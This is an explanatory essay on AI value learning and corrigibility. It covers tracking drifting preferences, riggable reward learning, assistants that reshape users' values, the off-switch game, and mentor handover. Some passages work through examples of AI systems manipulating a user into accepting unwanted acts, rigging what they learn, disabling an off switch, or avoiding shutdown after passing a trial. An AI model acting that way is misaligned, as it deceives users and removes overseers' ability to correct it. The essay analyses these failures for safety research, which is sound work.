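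Suppose that she always objects to the multiples of some *k* from 1 to 1,000, but that *k* changes from time to time. As in Barzdin and Freivalds's scheme, the assistant predicts each label by a majority vote of the surviving sets, which here are those that fit every label since its last restart. When no set survives, it restarts with all 1,000 sets. It makes at most ten errors between restarts, because each error at least halves the number of surviving sets. It restarts only if she has changed her values since the previous restart. If at least 200 labels separate any two changes, its long-run error rate is at most 10 in 200, or 5%. This assistant never settles, and a log with no new entries for years would be a sign of failure for a person whose values keep changing like this.

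Tracking fails if the target moves too fast. Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts by Minimizing Disagreements*, consider gradual change and random examples. In a 1991 report with the same title, the speed of change is measured under the distribution that generates the examples, so a change counts for more if it affects acts that come up often. For two geometric classes, they prove that no algorithm can keep its error at ε if the target moves faster than a constant times ε²/*d*, where *d* measures how rich the class is. Roughly, the learner needs about *d*/ε recent examples to reach an error of ε, and the target mustn't move by more than about ε while the learner collects them. If the tolerated error is halved, the values can therefore change only a quarter as fast.

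Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, compare the learner with someone who has the whole record and could divide it into *k* + 1 sections, choosing the best available predictor for each. Their standard, which doesn't refer to true values, requires the learner to predict almost as well without this hindsight.

A system that tracks changing values usually lags behind them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) represents a user's values as a point in space. At each step, the assistant's model of the user moves a fraction λ of the way towards that point. If the user's values move a distance *v* per step, the gap settles at *v*/λ, where the model also moves *v* per step. With *v* = 0.002 and λ = 0.1, the gap is 0.02, or ten steps' worth of change.

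### Has she changed, or did she slip?

A label that contradicts an earlier one might reflect a change of values or just a lapse of attention. The assistant should trust the latest label if the values changed, but pool all the labels if attention lapsed. After four answers of "objectionable" and one of "fine", it would conclude "fine" in the first case and "objectionable" in the second.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer to these between 6% and 20% of the time, more often when the comparison was difficult. The researchers also trained models on each person's answers from a single session. For the least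 consistent group, the models' errors clearly increased with time since training in three of four tests.

Some participants relied on fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have been tired or may have worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, and that a learner also needs people's reasons. Their study took place over days and used imaginary patients, so it is weak evidence about how a person's values change over six years.

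### Learning processes that the learner can bias

The assistant chooses when and how to question her, and these choices can affect what it learns even if her values stay the same. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while acting to maximise it. In its main example, a child adopts the career recommended by the first parent it asks. The banker reward function is easy to satisfy and yields 10, while the doctor reward function yields 1.

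They call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that the agent can discover it but not alter it. A process is *unriggable* if the agent's actions can't change the *expected* reward function, which is the average of the candidates weighted by how likely the agent is to end up with each. Otherwise it is *riggable*. The child's case depends on what it believes about its parents:

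| The child's belief | Type of process | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| they agree, but it doesn't know on which career | uninfluenceable | either parent's answer reveals the same fact |
| each is equally likely to recommend either career, independently of the other | unriggable but influenceable | the odds are even whichever parent it asks, but if they disagree, its choice of parent decides |
| the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | riggable | it chooses its career by choosing a parent |

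In the riggable case, the child will even give up reward to get the answer it prefers. If asking the mother reduces the reward by one point under both reward functions, the child still asks her and earns 9 instead of 1, even though asking the father would have been better under either function.

An agent may also avoid asking. In one simulation, both parents would have said "doctor" if asked. As long as the agent asked neither, its learning process gave the banker and doctor reward functions a probability of one half each, so the agent went straight for the banker's money. It scored 4.9 on average when the two reward functions were weighted equally, but −0.1 under the doctor reward function alone.

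Unriggable processes can go wrong too. Suppose a coin toss decides which colour an agent plays at chess, and its reward function rewards a win for that colour. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be given the other colour's reward function instead. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

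Armstrong and colleagues show that a designer can make any such process uninfluenceable by defining the reward as what the agent would have learned under some fixed default policy. For example, the assistant's target could be what she would have answered if it had asked her every Monday in the same neutral words. The assistant would then gain nothing by asking her when she is tired and agreeable. But the designer has to define all of this in advance, and a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

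### Rewards that the system can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a system whose actions can change the person's values. Its *dynamic reward MDP* adds to the usual model a parameter θ that represents the person's cognitive state, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and each action can affect the next θ as well as the next state of the world. The problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal under the reward functions of every θ that the person could reach.

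In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He now wants never to see them, but after the change he would always want to. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows both reward functions and how Bob would change, so more evidence wouldn't settle which reward function it should follow.

They define a policy as influencing the person's reward if it makes the probabilities of her future reward functions different from what they would be if the system did nothing. An objective creates an *incentive* for influence if every optimal policy influences her reward. Suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's rewards, each as he would judge it at the time. The first conspiracy theory scores −100 and each later one scores 100, so converting him is optimal if the system plans at least three steps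 ahead. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time have a similar objective.

Making a system plan less far ahead removes this incentive but can create others. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but loses the user's trust later, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

### Stability that the assistant produces

Suppose two assistants each conjecture that a person objects only to acts 3 and 7, but she is beginning to mind act 12, which is replacing her friends' messages with summaries. The first assistant waits for her to object and then revises its conjecture. The second mentions every morning how much time the summaries save, until she no longer minds them. The second assistant's log for the year contains no revisions, and all 365 of her labels match its conjecture.

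Without such influence, 365 random matches would be good evidence for the conjecture, but here the assistant has prevented the labels that would have refuted it. Its conjecture is correct about her current values, but its record doesn't show whether it learned those values or changed them to fit. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) likewise argues that satisfying expressed preferences doesn't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they want.

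The assistant doesn't need to intend any of this. If its developers reward it for needing few corrections, training can favour whatever makes her correct it less. Amin and colleagues suggest that a suboptimal policy shouldn't count as a mistake if the person doesn't notice it. This is reasonable while her values are fixed, but if the assistant can change them, it can reduce the number of mistakes counted by lowering her standards.

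The model of Tomašev and colleagues shows how accurate tracking can hide such an effect. Their users try to adapt to changing circumstances, while the assistant pulls them back towards its slightly outdated model of them. For a single user with the paper's default settings, their formulas give these long-run distances:

| Strength of the assistant's pull | From the user's values to the assistant's model | From the user's values to those that suit the circumstances |
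|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.24 |

The assistant tracks the user equally well in all three cases, but in the last one the user is six times as far behind as without the pull. Tomašev and colleagues use the term *trust trap* for a situation in which a user keeps relying on an assistant because the two agree, while both are out of date. The model assumes that some set of values suits the circumstances best, which many people would dispute. But the middle column doesn't depend on the pull, so an assistant that measured only its own tracking error couldn't detect its influence on the user.

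Detecting the assistant's influence would require knowing how the user would have changed without it. A company could withhold the morning remarks from randomly chosen users and compare the groups. This would estimate the average influence, but not the influence on any one person.

### Which of her values should count?

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later orders fast food. They compare eight objectives for such cases and find a serious flaw in each. Six of them correspond to these positions:

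| Values that count | Argument for them | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| those she has at the start | the system gains nothing by changing values it will ignore | they prevent her from changing her mind |
| those she has at each moment | she is the one living through that moment | the system gains by making her easier to please |
| those she has at the end | people often judge better in hindsight | any influence is acceptable if she ends up approving |
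| those she would have had without the system | she can still develop naturally | the system can't help her improve on that development |
| those she would endorse on reflection | they leave out her errors and biases | someone has to decide which reflection counts |
| those of every version of her she could become | no version is worse off than without the system | often only doing nothing satisfies them all |

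The argument for her starting values is incorrect. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that follows his starting values will push him to become a poet and remain one, changing his values in the process and ignoring his later misery. The philosopher L. A. Paul's work suggests another objection. Some experiences change people in ways they can't foresee, and an assistant that holds someone to her present values may keep her from having such experiences.

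Giving authority to her final values has the opposite problem, since Bob's conversion would be acceptable by that standard. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to the standard way of training chatbots, in which people rate answers after reading them. That method can reward flattery. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise that weighs a person's past, present and future values together. But someone has to choose the weights, and a system that can influence her also affects which future values are weighed.

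Reflective endorsement seems to avoid giving Alice before the change authority over Alice after it, or the reverse. But it needs an account of which changes count as improvements, and the two might give different accounts. Her reflective verdict may also be computable only in the limit. Even a system with the right verdict could shift her actual values away from it, as happens with Derek if his wish to be a poet is the one he would endorse on reflection.

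The last position in the table avoids choosing between versions of her. A policy must be at least as good as inaction according to every reward function she could reach. Among such policies, the system picks one that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another. This allows influence that all the versions welcome, such as teaching her something they would all be glad to know. In Bob's case, it allows only inaction. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action is unambiguously good, designers should consider whether to build the system at all.

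## Acting well without proof of convergence

An assistant that can never prove it has converged on a person's values still has to decide how to act. It may not need to know all of her values to do this, since doing her a favour only requires finding one act she approves of.

### Finding one approved act

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, studied this weaker goal for languages. Their learner receives positive data, as in Gold's model, but at each step it outputs a string instead of a conjecture about the whole language. It *generates in the limit* if, from some step on, every string it outputs belongs to the language and hasn't yet appeared in the data. It gets no feedback on its outputs. They proved that a single algorithm can do this for every countable list of infinite languages, as long as it can check whether any given string belongs to any given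 language on the list. This includes many lists for which identification is impossible.

For the theorem to help the assistant choose acts, the person has to name acts she approves of. If she voiced only objections, the theorem would give the assistant a way to find new acts she minds. Suppose the acts are numbered from 0, and she approves of either all of them or all but one. No learner can identify this class from positive data. But the assistant can always perform the second-lowest-numbered act she hasn't yet approved. If the exception is act 40, then once she has approved acts 0 to 39, act 40 will always be the lowest-numbered unapproved act, so the assistant will never perform it again. If there is no exception, nothing the assistant does is wrong.

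Other classes need a more general method. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) notes that a learner can get stuck on a set that is too large if it generates from the first one that fits. Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this with *critical* sets. A set is critical if it contains all the approvals so far and lies inside every earlier set on the list that also contains them. The learner generates from the last critical set.

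Suppose the person approves of the even numbers, and the list contains four sets in this order: every act, the multiples of 3, the even numbers and the multiples of 4.

| Approvals so far | Sets that still fit | Last critical set | Lowest new act in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 12 | all four | multiples of 3 | 3 (wrong) |
| 0, 12, 8 | every act, even numbers, multiples of 4 | multiples of 4 | 4 (right) |
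| 0, 12, 8, 6 | every act, even numbers | even numbers | 2 (right) |

In the second row, the assistant uses the wrong set but chooses an act she approves of, and the general proof relies on the same effect. Any earlier set that doesn't contain the whole target lacks some approved act, and her approval of that act eventually rules that set out. From then on, the target is critical. Every critical set after the target on the list lies inside the target, so the learner can safely generate from any of them. On an infinite list, the learner considers only the first *t* sets at step *t*, so it may keep moving to new sets forever while all its acts are right.

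### What the weaker goal leaves out

If the list is finite, the assistant can even know when it will make no more mistakes. Some groups of sets on the list may have only finitely many acts in common. Suppose the largest of these finite overlaps contains 12 acts. Once she has approved 13 different acts, the sets that still fit all contain those 13, so their overlap must be infinite. Every act in that overlap is safe, whichever of those sets is hers. For example, if the only candidates are the multiples of 6 and the even numbers, the assistant knows from the first day that multiples of 6 are safe, although it may never learn which set is hers.

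With an infinite list, the assistant generally has no such certificate. If she approves of all acts but one, any act she hasn't mentioned might be the exception, so the assistant can never be sure about its next act. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) showed in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* that no learner that can only check membership can guarantee a deadline for every countable list, if the deadline may depend on her set but not on the order in which she names its members. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) contrasts their result with Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem, which needs only membership checks but sets no such deadline.

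Another drawback is that the learner may confine itself to an ever smaller part of the target, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare to *mode collapse*, where a generative model produces only a narrow range of outputs. An assistant could spend years archiving newsletters, with her full approval, and never do anything else for her. Requiring it to be willing to perform all the acts she approves of, and no others, would bring back the original problem. Its list of acts would then be a conjecture about her set and would have to become correct and stay correct, which no learner can achieve for the class with at most one exception.

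It can also be impossible to detect errors from approvals alone. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) studies the detection of a language model's errors in Gold's setting. In the running example, suppose an assistant is willing to perform every act, and a checker must work out from the person's approvals whether she minds any of them. If she minds at most one act, the checker fails on the same kind of stream that a learner fails on. She withholds approval of one act until the checker answers "yes", then approves it and withholds approval of another. The checker answers "yes" infinitely often, although she approves of every act. With labelled data, the checker could answer "no" until she labelled an act "objectionable", so it would change its answer at most once.

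### Asking before acting

An assistant that performs only acts it is fairly sure about will miss some of the most valuable ones. It could instead propose an act and let the person decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this choice. A robot can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

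Suppose the assistant could cancel a user's family dinner that clashes with a work deadline. Cancelling is worth 10 to her if she puts work first this week and −20 if she doesn't. She knows which is true, but the assistant can only estimate the probability.

| Option | Value if she puts work first with probability 0.6 | Value if the probability is 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel without asking | −2 | 9.7 |
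| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Propose it and let her decide | 6 | 9.9 |

Asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 in the first case because she blocks the cancellation whenever it would be bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the act is good or bad.

At a probability of 99%, though, asking adds only 0.2. If an interruption subtracts 0.5, the assistant should stop asking once the probability exceeds 97.5%. Her mistakes also make asking less worthwhile. At 60%, asking is still best unless she decides wrongly more than 43% of the time. At 99%, an error rate of just over 2% makes it better to cancel without asking, even if the interruption itself has no downside. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that shouldn't offer an off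 switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

They also derive a formula for the case where the robot's belief about the value of the act has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of asking over the next best option is

σ²*D* − |μ|*C*,

where *C* is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and *D* is the average rate at which her probability of allowing the act rises with its value. As the robot learns, σ² shrinks towards zero and so does the first term. If she sometimes errs, *C* doesn't shrink to zero, so the advantage eventually becomes negative unless μ is zero. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a person of bounded rationality: the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

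### Why the lack of a certificate doesn't guarantee deference

An assistant that can never be certain of a person's values need not always defer to her. Proving convergence requires ruling out every rival hypothesis, however improbable, but whether to ask her depends on the stakes and on the probability of the rivals that would change the decision at hand. The assistant's probability that she puts work first could rise from 0.99 to 0.999 and then to 0.9999 without ever reaching 1, while the benefit of asking falls from 0.2 to 0.02 and then to 0.002. Some doubts give it no reason to ask. While the calendar works, for example, the assistant should check it under both the chore reward and the hobby reward, so it doesn't need to ask which reward is correct.

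A certificate would not make her oversight unnecessary either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a person may know a fact about the world that the robot lacks. An assistant could know exactly how much she values family dinners but not that her brother is flying in for this one.

Designers could try to keep the assistant asking by making it more uncertain than its evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this strengthened the incentive to ask, but the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. A mismatch reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

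The off-switch game also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call an important limitation. Suppose the assistant could disable its off switch, read her old messages until it knew whether she puts work first, and then cancel the dinner or leave it alone. If the probability that she puts work first is 0.6, this plan is worth 6, the same as asking her when she always decides correctly. If she decides wrongly one time in ten, asking is worth only 4.6, so the assistant does better by disabling the switch.

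AI safety researchers call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. Uncertainty gives a system a reason to defer to a person only while it can still learn from her reactions. Once it has learned all it can, it averages over any remaining uncertainty and behaves as if it had a fixed reward function. If it foresees this, it may already have a reason to avoid being switched off. Some researchers don't see a problem here. They assume that the learning ends at the right values, so the system should be at least as good at pursuing what the person wants as she is at correcting the system.

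Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen if it doesn't. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the framework behind the off-switch game. In his example, a safe option is always worth 1 to the person. A risky option is worth 2 or −50 to her with equal probability, and only she knows which. In one case in ten, a programming error reverses a sign, so the robot calculates that the risky option is worth 2 or 54. A faulty robot therefore prefers the risky option whatever it learns from her, and has no reason to obey if she tells it to shut down.

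In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and the risky option is worth −50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. The other cases contribute at most 1.9, so she loses on average, whatever instructions she gives. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown commands, she can recommend the safe option and switch the robot off if it takes the other path. This is worth 0.9 to her on average. But if a faulty robot can avoid the place where the off switch works, it will, and she again loses on average.

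More evidence won't correct the faulty robot, because its beliefs don't converge to the truth. A trial period may not expose the fault either. Carey discusses a proposal in which the robot obeys the person for a while and then relies on its own judgement only if it has predicted her choices well. Suppose the robot is an email assistant that treats archiving and deleting a message as the same action, "clear the message". When she archives each newsletter, it correctly predicts that she will clear it, so it passes the trial and then deletes them all.

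Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be a small module that engineers can verify and that works even if much of the rest of the system is wrong. The system must also have no incentive to remove the module. Nayebi's design in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* also doesn't derive deference from uncertainty. It scores deference, access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself separately, and ranks them in strict order of priority. Obedience can also follow from value learning itself, but only under demanding conditions. *Human Control* (2023) proves one such result under four conditions, including that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the system knows what she has observed.

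### Does a nearly right learner correct itself?

A more optimistic argument is that a value learner doesn't have to start with the right values, because one that starts close enough will find its own way to them. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* compares the acceptable starting points to a basin in which everything flows to the same place. In the discussion below the essay, one comment goes further and claims that value learning converges "by construction", unless the learner's initial probabilities are badly wrong. The argument needs at least four premises:

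1. The system is willing to replace its current values and aims to replace them with the person's.
2. Its hypothesis class contains her values and the true link between her values and her behaviour.
3. The evidence eventually distinguishes her values from every rival that would lead to worse actions.
4. The system's mistakes along the way don't distort the evidence or end the process.

The essay acknowledges a difficulty with the first premise. A system that uses its current values to judge a proposal to replace them will always reject it, so the system needs some other standard. The essay argues that a sufficiently capable system would realise that its purpose is whatever its makers intended. A commenter replies that it might realise this and not care. The reply seems right, since a system can know what its makers intended without having the goal of carrying it out. Designers would have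 to build that goal in, which would satisfy the first premise but not necessarily the other three.

The second premise shows that starting close to the truth is the wrong requirement for convergence. Suppose a person takes 60% of her mother's calls. One assistant considers only the hypotheses that she takes 59% and that she takes 20%. It starts very close to the truth and will almost certainly settle on 59%, but it can never reach 60%. A second assistant starts almost certain that she takes 90% and gives 60% a probability of one in a million. It needs only about 45 calls, on average, before it considers 60% more probable than 90%. Convergence depends on whether the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers and whether the evidence can distinguish it from the others, and a learner can start near the truth without meeting either condition.

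The third premise fails for some of the most important questions about a person, such as whether someone who scrolls on her phone past midnight wants to scroll or to sleep. An assistant that starts with the wrong interpretation may keep it no matter how long it observes her. The fourth premise fails if the assistant can influence what it learns, for example by choosing whom to ask or by gradually persuading her to accept its mistakes.

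The argument also needs an ideal for the system to move towards. The essay says that this ideal is uncomputable and may not even be well defined, but argues that a clear direction of improvement is enough. If there are two slightly different ideals, a system far from both can move closer to both, and has to choose between them only when it gets near. This is reasonable, but the system also needs evidence about which direction is an improvement, so the second and third premises still matter.

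*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* discusses an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who doesn't expect value learners to correct themselves in this way. If an agent inherits a distorted version of a person's preferences, he expects the distortion to persist or grow as the agent builds successors. He argues instead that there is a basin of attraction around *corrigibility*, the disposition to accept and assist correction. In his view, even an agent that knows the person's preferences only roughly can tell that she would want it to know them better, so it will help her improve its understanding.

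This version relies on people noticing what needs correcting. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* compares the process to building a cargo ship and testing it only on a lake. The builders can fix every leak they find there without learning whether the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Similarly, a person can correct an assistant until she finds nothing wrong with it, and its log will then show no new corrections even if faults remain. A commenter suggests that a corrigible system could report problems as it begins to encounter new conditions. The author agrees that this could happen in some cases but expects many of the changes to be too quick or too messy to catch.

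### When a small error is enough

An assistant that believes a person takes 59% of her mother's calls, when she takes 60%, will probably do no harm. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) works out when a small error in the learned values could be disastrous. It calls learned values *catastrophic* if optimising them ever more strongly is certain to bring the expected human value down to its minimum.

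In their example, an AI system controls two railway switches. Both trains should go straight, and if both turn, they crash.

| Trains that turn | Human value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| only train 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| only train 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| both (crash) | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The learned values are right about three of the four outcomes, but a system that maximises them will cause the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if the world has finitely many states, and people rate them differently but none as perfect, an error about a single state can be catastrophic. Twenty switches have more than a million possible settings, and the system could be right about all but one.

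In worlds that vary continuously, provably no limit on the size and frequency of errors is strict enough to rule out the worst outcome, short of requiring perfect agreement with the true values. The inferred values can always match the true ones except for a narrow spike at the worst possible state. Even a system that cares about everything people care about can weigh those things wrongly. For example, a restaurant's system that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

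These theorems prove that catastrophic values exist, but they don't show that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues say that a system wouldn't naturally learn the spike, and that they would need a probability distribution over learned values to estimate the risk. But the theorems do expose a gap in statistical stopping rules. Even if the assistant is guaranteed to be right about 99.9% of randomly chosen acts, it may still be wrong about the act it chooses, because it looks for the act with the highest learned value, and that value may be high because of an error.

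Cross and colleagues therefore suggest limiting how strongly a system optimises. They mention *quantilisers*, proposed by Taylor in 2016, which choose at random from a top-rated share of actions instead of always taking the highest-rated one. Suppose the assistant has 1,000 possible actions, and a disastrous one has the highest learned value. An assistant that maximises will choose it every time, while one that picks at random from the top 10% will choose it one time in 100. However, the second assistant will often pass over the best action when its learned values are correct.

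### Handing over in unfamiliar situations

Another approach is to let a system optimise in familiar situations and hand control to someone else in new ones. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an idealised agent of this kind, based on AIXI. It has one or more trusted *mentors*, which can be people or other AI systems. Its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows for a very bad reward of −*L*. After a long run of good rewards, the agent believes it could lose far more than it could gain by trying something new.

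The agent hands control to a mentor whenever the value it predicts, averaged over the discounted future, is −1 or below. Suppose *L* is 99 and the agent assigns probability *p* to receiving −99 at every step from now on. The value it predicts is then at most 1 − 100*p*, so it hands over control once *p* reaches 2%. If *L* is 9,999, 0.02% is enough.

New situations raise *p* because past evidence can't refute the hypothesis that they will end in disaster. If the person has never had to plan a funeral, all the evidence so far is consistent with disaster following the first one. The agent's prior, like AIXI's, favours simple hypotheses but gives every computable one some weight. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if *L* is large enough, the agent's own optimisation will never be the first to cause an event that a short enough program can recognise; a mentor has to cause it first. Each extra bit in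 the program's length doubles the *L* that the theorem requires. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, whose incentive to ask fades as it becomes more confident, this agent stays cautious about the first funeral even when it is confident about familiar situations.

The agent also hands control to its mentors at random times so that it can learn from them. The chance that it starts one of these handovers is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. In the long run, it does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step.

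The number of steps at which it hands over for safety has a finite expected value, at most

(*L*/(1 − γ)) ln(1/*w*),

where γ is the discount factor and *w* is the initial probability that the agent gives to the true environment. With *L* = 99, γ = 0.9 and *w* of one in a million, this is about 13,700 steps. Like a limit on mistakes, it doesn't indicate when the last one will come. The agent's confidence that its rewards will never turn negative can grow more slowly than any computable function. But its confidence about the next few steps usually grows much sooner, and that is enough for the proof. So the agent can act well most of the time without being sure about its whole future.

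These guarantees depend on strong conditions. No program can run the ideal agent, although Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks could approximate it. The true environment has to be among the agent's hypotheses, and the mentors have to be safe. If an assistant's mentor is the person it works for, it would be no safer than her own decisions in situations that are new to both of them. The agent can't tell good novelties from bad ones, so it may never achieve anything its mentors couldn't. It might also build a successor without the same restrictions, and a mentor who later took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.
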